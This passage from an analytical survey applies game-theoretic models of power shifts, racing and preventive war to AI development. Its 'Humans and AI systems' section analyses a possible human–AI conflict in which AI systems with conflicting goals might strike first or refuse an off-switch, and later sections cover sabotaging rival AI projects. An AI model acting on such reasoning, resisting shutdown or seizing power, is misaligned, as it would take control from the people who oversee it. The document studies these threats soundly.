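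The results fit the theory less closely than these numbers suggest. The first 30 rounds were guaranteed and the game could end at random only after that, so a δ of 0.75 describes only the end of the game. High demand first occurred in round 6, when a player who cheated could gain 17 but risked losing at least 24 rounds of cooperation, worth about 128 in expected earnings. Cooperation still dropped. Players may have reacted to the immediate temptation without working out all the future consequences, which would make real agreements more fragile in high-stakes rounds than the equilibrium test implies. Each version of this treatment also had only 24 pairs, and support for the theory was weaker in further sessions that Rojas designed to account for risk aversion.

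Joint cooperation rose from 51% to 59% with the first set of payoffs and stayed at 71% with the second when players learned the level of demand only after choosing. This fits the theory, because players who cannot predict a boom can compare only the average gain from cheating, 6.68, with the punishment, 15.96. As with an uncertain jump date, better information about when the temptation will peak can make cooperation harder.

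Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, ran a similar test on pricing algorithms. Two sellers of the same product used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each price by trial and error. Demand was high or low with equal probability, and both algorithms saw it before choosing one of 11 prices between 0 and 5. A monopolist would have charged 5 when demand was high and 3 when it was low. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and examined the prices after learning had settled.

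| | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common pattern | The same price in both states | A lower price when demand is high |
| Share of sessions | 49% | 49% |
| Average price, low demand | 2.66 | 2.11 |
| Average price, high demand | 2.66 | 1.05 |
| Share of the best collusive profit | 81% | 40% |

At δ = 0.76, the algorithms gave up high prices in booms. This looks like the pattern Rotemberg and Saloner predicted, but in theory it should appear only among less patient agents, with δ below 0.583. An equilibrium test would therefore have overestimated how much cooperation these agents could sustain.

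Ye also forced one algorithm to undercut the other. At δ = 0.96, the smallest possible cut was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high. Undercutting usually led to several rounds of low prices before both algorithms returned to the old price, so punishment sustained these agreements. At δ = 0.76, undercutting was profitable about 55% of the time. High prices there survived mostly because of how the algorithms learned, and a more capable agent could probably have exploited them.

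The constant price at δ = 0.96 depends on the algorithms' memory, which held the last pair of prices but not the state of demand in which the sellers had charged them. When Ye added that state to the memory, 57% of sessions ended with higher prices in booms, as theory predicts for patient firms. A simulation of a capability jump should therefore test whether its result changes if agents can remember when the jump occurred.

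Partial cooperation also failed when only one algorithm could observe demand. The informed algorithm lowered its price in a boom, the other treated this as cheating, and the resulting price wars kept prices low whether demand was high or low. If only one player knows that a jump is coming, that player faces the same problem, because its partner may mistake a sensible reduction in cooperation for cheating.

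*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) studies firms whose costs change over time, where each firm knows only its own costs. If each firm's agreed price depended on its cost, a firm with high costs could pretend to have low ones to charge less and win more customers. In a wide range of cases, the best symmetric arrangement for patient firms is a single fixed price whatever their costs. Less patient firms can't always sustain that price, because a firm whose costs have just fallen is too tempted to undercut it. They can sometimes keep the agreement going with an "escape clause" that lets such a firm charge less without retaliation.

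## Testing whether any agreement can survive a shift in power

A player who would break the old agreement after a jump might keep a different one, with new terms, payments, or an arrangement where the players take turns exploiting each other. The earlier tests check such agreements one at a time. Powell derived a condition under which no agreement can prevent waste. Roughly, the condition holds if one player's power will grow by more in a single round than the players could gain by making a deal.

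### A condition that rules out every efficient agreement

An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. War over a territory is inefficient because it destroys something that the two sides could have divided. The theory of repeated games explains this inefficiency poorly, because patient players in an inefficient equilibrium always have a better one available. Powell therefore looked for games in which every equilibrium is inefficient.

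His condition uses these quantities, each a discounted total from the current round onwards unless stated otherwise:

- M₁ and M₂ are the players' guaranteed payoffs over the whole remaining game.
- M₁′ is player 1's expected guaranteed payoff as it will stand next round.
- B is the most that the two players could get between them.

The bargaining surplus is B − (M₁ + M₂), which is what the players have left to share once each has what it could secure alone. Suppose no payoff is ever negative, and call any course of play that wastes nothing an efficient path. No efficient equilibrium exists if every efficient path includes a state in which

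δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂),

or the same with the players' roles swapped. The left-hand side is the expected rise in player 1's guaranteed payoff, with next round's value discounted.

To prove this, suppose an efficient equilibrium exists and play has reached such a state. Player 1 gets at least 0 in this round. From the next round on it gets at least M₁′, because otherwise it would leave the agreement and secure M₁′ alone. Its share is therefore worth at least δM₁′ today. The two players cannot get more than B together, so player 2 gets at most B − δM₁′. But the inequality rearranges to M₂ > B − δM₁′, so player 2 could secure more by abandoning the agreement, which means the agreement is not an equilibrium.

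The condition cannot hold when the same game repeats. M₁′ then equals M₁, so the left-hand side is −(1 − δ)M₁, which is zero or negative. The surplus is never negative, because together the players can always get at least what each can secure alone. In the running example at δ = 0.9, a guaranteed 1 per round is worth 10 to each player and mutual cooperation is worth 60 to the pair, so the left-hand side is −1 and the surplus is 40. The condition also does not hold at δ = 0.4, where steady cooperation is not an equilibrium, so a game can pass this test and still fail the earlier ones.

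A capability jump alone does not meet the condition. Suppose that from the next round on player 1 can secure 4 per round alone, while mutual cooperation still produces 6 for the pair. At δ = 0.9, player 1's guaranteed payoff, M₁, is 37, which already includes the jump because player 2 cannot stop it. The left-hand side is still −1. Now suppose player 2 can attack, but only before the jump, and that an attack leaves player 1 with 1 per round and player 2 with 3 per round forever. M₁ falls to 10 and M₂ rises to 30. The left-hand side is now 36 − 10 = 26, which exceeds the surplus of 20, so no efficient equilibrium exists. A modeller should therefore ask what the declining player could do today to secure a payoff before the other becomes stronger.

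### A rising and a declining state

In Powell's model of a rising and a declining state, that option is a war for the whole territory. The territory is worth 1 per round. The rising state would win a war now with probability p and a war next round with probability p + Δ. War lowers the declining state's payoff by d per round and the rising state's by r per round.

By fighting now, the declining state secures an average of 1 − p − d per round. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory in this round. From the next round on, the rising state can secure p + Δ − r by fighting, which leaves the declining state at most 1 − (p + Δ − r). With a weight of 1 − δ on this round and δ on the later ones, waiting is worth at most 1 − δ(p + Δ − r). The declining state fights if 1 − p − d is larger than that, which simplifies to

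δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.3 and both costs at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.015 + 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.21, so any shift above about 0.22 makes war certain. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.7, the declining state gets 0.6 by fighting and at most 0.43 by waiting. The rising state would like to promise it more, but once strong it can secure 0.6 per round by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise the other side more than 0.4. Patience supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it means that smaller shifts lead to war. At δ = 0.5, only a shift above 0.6 would force a war.

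A player with a temporary lead also faces a decline in power. Powell shows this with de Figueiredo's model of two political parties. A party in office can protect its law from repeal, but protection makes the law work less well. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, each party's law is worth half as much while the other's is in force, and the rival has not protected its own. A party that expects to hold office half the time protects its law if that preserves at least 71% of the law's value. The threshold falls to 44% for a party that expects to hold office only a fifth of the time. A firm or state whose technical lead will soon disappear might likewise accept a large loss to make its advantage permanent.

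Two years later, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell traced wars caused by first-strike advantages to the same mechanism. A side that decides not to strike gives the other side the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and that war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory. Each side then needs at least 0.6 of the territory to hold back, so no division can satisfy both.

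It is unclear how often real power shifts are this fast. Powell had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he also thought it very hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. He considers the direct evidence strongest for legislatures, where a single election can transfer power. De Figueiredo found, for example, that when their political position was weak, fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending.

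### Slow shifts can also force a war

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. If the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 takes five rounds, the shift per round is 0.08, far below 0.22, so the condition does not hold. But Krainin extended the analysis to shifts that last many rounds and showed that slow, persistent shifts can also cause war.

The reasoning above explains why if the modeller looks more than one round ahead. Suppose peace lasts for k rounds, by which time the rising state's chance of winning is pₖ. From then on it can secure pₖ − r, even if it accepted nothing until then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 − δᵏ(pₖ − r) to the declining state, which fights now if, for any k,

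δᵏ(pₖ − r) > p + d.

When k = 1, this is Powell's condition. The table applies both versions to a rising state that starts at 0.3, with δ = 0.95 and costs of 0.1. Fighting immediately gives the declining state 0.6 in every row.

| Final chance of winning | Rounds taken | Shift per round | Powell's condition | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
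| 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | Met | 0.53 | No |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.06 | Not met | 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 | Met | 0.43 | No |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.08 | Not met | 0.54 | No |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.04 | Not met | 0.64 | Yes |

In the second row, the rising state could take nothing for five rounds and half the territory in every round after that. Both sides would then do at least as well as by fighting at any point. No such division exists in the fourth row, although Powell's condition does not detect this. The condition also fails to detect that war is unavoidable in the ten-round ramp described earlier as slow enough for peace, where war cost each side only 0.05. In that ramp, δᵏ(pₖ − r) reaches 0.39, which exceeds the p + d of 0.35. With such low costs, the shift would have to take at least 13 rounds for peace to be possible.

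Looking several rounds ahead also keeps the result from depending on round length. Suppose the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 takes a year and δ is 0.95 per year. With yearly rounds, Powell's condition holds. With monthly rounds, the shift is only about 0.03 per round and the condition fails, even though the two states are the same. The multi-round version of the condition gives the same answer in both cases, because twelve monthly rounds discount payoffs by the same amount as one yearly round.

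### Bargaining over the shift itself

If a large shift in power would provoke a war, the rising state could offer to give up some of its power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this option to a two-round bargaining model by letting the states negotiate over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that every equilibrium is then peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

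The numbers above show why the rising state would agree. If its chance of winning is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7, the declining state attacks, and the rising state gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per round. Suppose the rising state instead gives up enough capability to halve the jump, so that its chance of winning stops at 0.5. It can then take nothing this round and 0.4 in each later round, an average of 0.38, which is nearly double its payoff from war. The declining state gets an average of 0.62, slightly more than it would get from war.

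Chadefaux cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. The treaty limited the navies of five countries, and fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones were scrapped. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

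In a less encouraging example of his, France ordered its troops on 30 July 1914 to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order, and the two countries were at war within days. Chadefaux also suggests that wars of pre-emption are rare because states restrain themselves before a crisis develops, often without visible negotiation. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both open bargaining and its absence would count as support.

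He identifies several situations in which bargaining over power can fail:

- **The capability comes in one piece.** A state cannot acquire part of its first nuclear weapon. Giving the weapon up may concede too much, and keeping it may concede too little.
- **The capability is hard to hand over.** A state cannot transfer its experience or unlearn what it knows. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge wins wars only in combination with material resources, which a state can give up.
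- **Power and prosperity have the same source.** A country may refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. If the rising state is also less patient than the declining one, war can be unavoidable.
- **A third party is watching.** A state that disarms to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against the others.
- **Leaders cannot bind their successors.** A later government may abandon the agreed limits. Signing can also be dangerous in itself, as when an attacker tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he had accepted a naval agreement in 1930.

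The result also assumes that each side can see what the other has given up, so it does not cover secret investment in power. Before concluding that a jump leads to war, a modeller should add the option of capping the jump and check whether any of these obstacles removes that option.

### How the fighting ends

In Powell's model a war ends because one side takes everything, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory. They ask why a state that went to war because it could not trust its enemy's promises would trust them when it signs the peace.

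They answer with a model in which war is a series of battles and the two sides can negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. A side that attacks while the other is holding back cannot collapse in that battle, so both are tempted to break any peace by surprise. Let c be the chance that a battle ends in a collapse, and let T be the number of battles that the two sides' combined resources, including the disputed prize, could still pay for. Another battle is certain if

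c²(T − 1) + (1 − c)ᵀ > 1.

With c at 0.5, this holds if the resources would last for at least five battles, but not for only four. Fighting therefore makes peace possible by destroying the resources a surprise attack could win. With c at 0.3, fighting is certain until there are enough resources left for fewer than twelve battles.

Even then, peace requires both sides to fear a long war if they break it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that a threat to fight to the end is hard to believe when both sides would rather settle as soon as possible. When their model accounts for this, the sides can make peace only at certain points in the war. By then, both may be worse off than if one of them had conceded the prize at the start.

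The shift in power in this model comes from surprise attacks, so the result does not transfer directly to a capability jump. Using up resources in a war does not stop a rival's research unless the fighting also destroys what the research depends on. A model that lets a war end in a settlement should specify how the war affected the jump, because the original problem returns if the rising side can resume its growth as soon as the war ends.

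### A laboratory test

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested a closely related model by the political scientist James Fearon. He paired students anonymously, using 36 in each of two treatments. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B refused, each paid a one-off cost of 0.2 and a lottery awarded the prize to one of them for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 after that, so B had a reason to refuse early.

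The treatments differed only in the chance of another round, which was 0.7 or 0.3. In theory, B should refuse every first-round offer at 0.7, because the bad rounds to come matter too much. At 0.3, A should offer 0.73 and B should accept. Students played the whole sequence of pairings twice, and the table gives the share of first-round offers they refused.

| First-round offers refused | Chance of another round 0.7 | Chance of another round 0.3 |
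|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

The difference for generous offers is large and statistically clear both times. The difference for all offers appears only the second time and is weaker (p = 0.08, one-sided). This is partly because players in the 0.3 treatment offered less than they should have, averaging 0.56 at first and 0.63 later, and the theory predicts that B would refuse such offers. Tingley thinks players learned the logic of the game with practice. In a separate test, students who had just attended a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the 95% interval ran from −5 to 25.

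The experiment supports the direction of the theory's predictions much better than their absolute values. In the treatment where conflict should have been certain, players still accepted 39% of generous offers after gaining experience. For human players, modellers should therefore take Powell's condition to mean that conflict becomes more likely, not that it will happen. Tingley also kept the shift at 0.4 throughout and varied only the chance of another round, so his results do not show whether people react to the size or speed of a shift as the condition implies. His players also could not bargain over the shift itself, a remedy he suggests for future experiments.

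### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies the argument to a possible conflict in which humanity is the declining side and AI systems are the rising one. He expects the systems' power to grow quickly because more data and computing reliably improve them, some abilities emerge suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. People could not trust the systems to keep a bargain made while the systems were weaker, so people might attack first, or the systems might foresee this and attack before people do.

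Besides roughly human-level power, the argument assumes that AI systems reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein gives three reasons for the assumption about goals. Companies want systems that pursue goals, because such systems can do more valuable work. Training shapes those goals only indirectly, so they may differ from what the developers intended. And almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and autonomy, which people also want to control. These reasons make a conflict plausible, but the model also depends on how strong the conflict is.

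Powell's condition for war depends heavily on how much the AI systems value people's resources. Suppose the systems would win a war today with probability 0.1, δ is 0.95 and war costs each side 0.1. War is certain if the systems' chance of winning will exceed 0.31 in the next round. If the systems value people's resources half as much as their own, they gain less by taking people's share and also suffer from people's losses in a war. They would therefore settle for less after the shift, and the threshold rises to 0.51. If they value people's resources at 80% of their own, no shift is large enough to force a war. This assumes that people know what the systems value. If people suspect worse goals, they will act on that suspicion.

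The damage from war matters just as much. If fighting would lower humanity's payoff by 0.5 per round, perhaps because AI systems run essential services, people would do better to attack only if the shift would raise selfish systems' chance of winning above 0.73. If fighting would lower humanity's payoff by more than about 0.76 per round, no shift would make attacking the better choice. This complicates another of Goldstein's arguments. He expects a war between humans and AI systems to escalate because the two sides lack shared conventions for limiting it, such as sparing civilians or respecting borders. A more destructive war would be worse, but expecting one also gives both sides more reason not to start it.

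Goldstein's argument about measurement also supports one of his explanations for war but weakens another. He points out that nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, so the two sides may disagree about who would win, which he treats as a separate cause of war. But a preventive attack makes sense only if people can foresee a large shift in the chance of victory, and his evidence that abilities emerge suddenly comes from test scores.

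He sees no obvious compromise over whether AI systems may improve themselves, since even a small improvement would make them more powerful. He expects similar trouble over an off-switch, because accepting one would make the systems weaker. The condition gives some reason to be less pessimistic. A small enough shift does not force a war, so a limited concession could be safe. Many small concessions could still add up to a dangerous one, as in the rise to 0.7 over five rounds, so an agreement would have to limit the total as well as each step.

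The largest difference from Powell's model is that the declining side, humanity, builds the rising side, AI. People decide whether to train the next system, and Goldstein recommends that they cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out self-improvement. This is Chadefaux's solution, except that people could carry it out without the AI's consent. But states and companies compete, and one that stops training more capable systems becomes weaker against those that continue, which is the third-party obstacle in Chadefaux's list.

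## Letting players choose the jump: races, secrecy and detection

In the tests so far, the players have no control over the jump. Real developers and states choose how fast to build capability, and their rivals can respond during the buildup. Whether this makes cooperation easier depends mainly on how soon the rivals notice it and what they can then do about it.

### When firms race and when they hold back

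In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm in their model chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the running total of those speeds. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The chance of disaster over a short time t is about λt, where λ (lambda) is the hazard rate.

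Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together. A firm races if it always develops at speed 1, and paces if it develops at speed g to stay level with the safety threshold.

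If both firms pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. Racing therefore leaves both firms better off if the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds λ. Either firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing alone, so no pacing agreement can last when λ is below this cutoff.

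Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race.

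| Hazard rate (λ) | Which is an equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and safety level. If the hazard rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, an equivalent constant rate replaces λ. Grim trigger, with racing as the punishment, gives the same lower cutoff when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

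With a discount rate of 3, a constant hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs. Pacing is then worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times each firm's initial rate of profit, and racing is worth 1 / (3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.34 times that rate. Both firms prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, so only pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. At g = 0.05 the lower cutoff is 0.95, so only racing is an equilibrium at that hazard. A higher top speed for capability raises the cutoffs. If it doubled to 2 while safety still advanced at 0.5, the lower cutoff would rise to (2 − 0.5)(2 − 1) = 1.5, and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. An acceleration like those in the data on AI progress could therefore end restraint even if nobody had broken an agreement.

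A sudden breakthrough shared by both firms could have the same effect. Capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms would give up growth and still face the hazard until safety caught up. With the numbers above, the model's formulas imply that if both firms are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, they do better by racing forever than by pausing. A jump of 0.1 would end pacing permanently, although safety would need only 0.2 units of time to catch up.

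### The value of a hidden lead

The modeller would have to add such a breakthrough from outside, because capability in this model moves continuously and never faster than speed 1. The closest a player can come to causing a jump is to conceal a lead. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a firm's new model stays internal for a fixed time L, the detection lag, and only then becomes public, earns profit and creates risk.

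A firm that secretly starts to race pulls ahead of its pacing rival at speed 1 − g. By the time the rival can see this, the lead is L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never catches up.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

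The first term is the profit earned before the rival's response takes effect. The second is the profit after that, including the benefit of the permanent lead. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.34, the same as racing from the start. As the lag L grows, the value of cheating rises towards 0.42, and it exceeds the 0.40 from pacing when L is above L* = 0.61. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium if and only if the lag is at most L*.

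At this limit the hidden lead is about 0.30. It raises the cheater's profit by 36% and lowers the deceived rival's by 46%, compared with a race in which the rival had kept level. The next table shows how the limit changes with the hazard.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L*) | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
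| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.61 has no meaning for real firms until the modeller fixes the unit. If one unit is a year, L* is about seven months, but the chance of disaster during a year of racing is 59% and a discount rate of 3 makes the firms extremely impatient. If one unit is ten years, L* is about six years and the chance of disaster is 9% a year. A modeller has to set the discount rate, profit growth and hazard in the same units before comparing L* with how long developers actually keep models to themselves.

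Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not be enough to bring it about, because racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every lag. The calculation may also be too optimistic for AI, since it gives the leader and the follower the same top speed. If a firm can use its hidden model to speed up its research, its lead keeps growing after discovery, and the tolerable lag is shorter.

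### Stopping when the rival may not notice

A firm that wants to end a race faces a different detection problem, because its restraint helps only if the rival learns of it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster, as if one lay at some unknown level of capability. The risk ends when both firms have stopped.

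If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops past the point where the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also prefer to stop.

Delay weakens this reasoning, but in their main example only a very long delay defeats it. They set the hazard at 1, the discount rate at 0.1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, and the rival learns of a stop after a random delay. Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if that delay averages more than 15 units of time, whereas disaster arrives after one unit on average. With an average delay of 15 units, the rival has about a 6% chance of learning of the stop before disaster. That small chance is enough to justify stopping because safely stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With a shorter average delay, every equilibrium ends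 the race eventually, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may race for too long.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be of a kind that never stops. At an average delay of two units, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
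| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race for ever |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that they race for ever has an upper limit |

If the chance that the rival is rational is 50%, two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most 4%.

Cooperation can fail as detection gets faster, then return as it gets faster still. Suppose the rival has an 8% chance of being rational. If the average delay in learning that a firm has stopped is three units, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. At a delay of one unit they cannot, because each does better by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. At half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the news usually reaches a rational rival in time. A modeller who tests only very slow and very fast detection would miss the range in between where cooperation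 fails.

These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing systems remain dangerous, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing relative to its level. Firms then have no reason to stop when the risk is severe but constant, because stopping doesn't reduce it. Firms already facing a high risk also have less future profit to protect.

### Secret arming and preventive attack

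The firms in these models can respond to a rival's advance only by changing their own speed, whereas states can attack. Powell's condition for unavoidable war takes the shift in power as given, but Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it perfectly, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the rival with a finished weapon. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

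Arming has to be worth its cost before any of this matters. The Debs and Monteiro condition for an investment too weak to justify its cost is

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

where w(1) and w(0) are what the arming state could expect from war with and without the new weapons, and k is the cost of the programme.

The earlier example of a rising state shows how secrecy creates both temptations. The state's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and would be 0.7 next round if it built a new weapon. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per round, δ is 0.95, and the state currently gets 0.3 of the territory. If it arms without being caught, it can take 0.6 from the next round on, for a discounted average of 0.585. If its rival discovers the programme and attacks, the state gets 0.2. If the programme itself lowers the state's payoff by the equivalent of 0.05 per round, arming is worthwhile unless the rival would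 discover at least 61% of such programmes.

The rival gets 0.6 per round by attacking now. By waiting, it gets 0.7 if the other state is not arming but only 0.415 if it is, so it attacks when it thinks arming is more than 35% likely. Suppose its suspicion starts at 50%. If its intelligence would uncover half of all secret programmes, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to 33%, and it waits. If it would uncover only a fifth, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to 44%, and it attacks even though the other state may well not be arming.

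Openness would help such a state, but it can also make the state more vulnerable. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq kept weapons inspectors out even though its pursuit of weapons of mass destruction was limited. Saddam Hussein had a military reason to keep them out, because they could have recorded the extent and location of Iraq's armaments, and Iraq's enemies might have used that information against it.

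AI also fits the theory less well than a weapons programme does. The same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train a system with military uses, so seeing the investment doesn't reveal its purpose. Even the developer may not know in advance which abilities a new system will have. Perfect visibility also preserves peace in this theory only if an attack is a credible response. In the race between firms, where no one can attack, racing remains an equilibrium even when each firm sees everything the other does.

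### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a response short of war, in which rivals disable a state's AI project before it is finished. They expect rivals to do this because a state with an AI far more capable than theirs would endanger them if it kept control of the AI, since it could dominate them, and also if it lost control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

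The methods escalate, starting with spies who learn what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers can then secretly corrupt its data or degrade its training. If that fails, a rival could openly attack the computers that run the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, since building underground would take three to five times as long, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave the project open to hackers and insiders.

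Sabotage that only stops the project must be very reliable to deter it. In the arming example, a state whose programme fails loses only the 0.05 it invested, because it keeps its 0.3 of the territory. The rival would have to stop at least 82% of attempts to deter the state, compared with 61% if discovery led to war. Projects that require a larger investment are easier to deter. If the investment were 0.15, stopping 47% of attempts would be enough.

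Timing matters as much as reliability. In a nuclear standoff, a state that suffers a first strike may still be able to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize that would justify a first strike as

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth 910 if π is 0.1, but only about 12 if π is 0.9. In a race to AI that outperforms people at everything, the paper argues, the loser has no second strike at all, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. Sabotage must therefore succeed before the project does. If a jump takes less time than detecting and disrupting it, the threat has no effect.

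Defences could also make the milder forms of attack ineffective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that frontier projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. They also recommend placing data centres far from cities and having states spell out in advance how they would escalate.

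Their advice on covert attacks is harder to reconcile with deterrence. They want every state to know that its rivals are ready to sabotage it, and they want no attack to be misread. But they also recommend attacks that leave few traces, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A state that puts a sabotaged run down to bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It may also retaliate against an innocent party after a run that failed by chance.

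The threat of sabotage may be more useful for obtaining information than for stopping projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use it to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. In the two-firm model, inspections would shorten L. A model should therefore represent sabotage with three separate numbers: the chance of detecting a project in time, the chance of stopping it once detected, and the chance that the attack leads to war.

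### Promising not to use the lead

A state that expects to pull ahead could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to the United States doing this. Losses that seem large today may mean little to a state that AI has made far more powerful, and a state's intentions may change once it has that power or new leaders.

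A large up-front sacrifice doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive state would make it too. In the arming example, if a preventive war would leave either kind of state with 0.2 per round, a restrained state that avoids the war keeps 0.3, a gain of 0.1 per round. An aggressive state that avoids it goes on to average 0.585, a gain of 0.385. The aggressive state would therefore accept any sacrifice that the restrained state would make to win its rival's trust.

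A deposit that the state loses only if it breaks its promise works better in principle. Once strong, the state could take an extra 0.3 per round, worth 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 in total at δ = 0.95. The deposit must therefore exceed 6, which is 20 times what the state now receives in a round. Reputational harm works the same way but may be too small, since voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise if they benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

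The strongest form of restraint would make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or always refuse to use them against other countries. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret system exists, that nobody has altered the known ones, and that these systems won't help build less restricted successors. Even a system that refused to attack anyone could help with research that led to new weapons.

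*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore proposes combining several partial measures and claims only that the approach deserves comparison with the alternatives. Modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is already unsure of the threat. In the arming example, lowering the rival's estimate of the probability of arming from 40% to 30% is enough. If the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, the reassurance only needs to last as long as the advantage.

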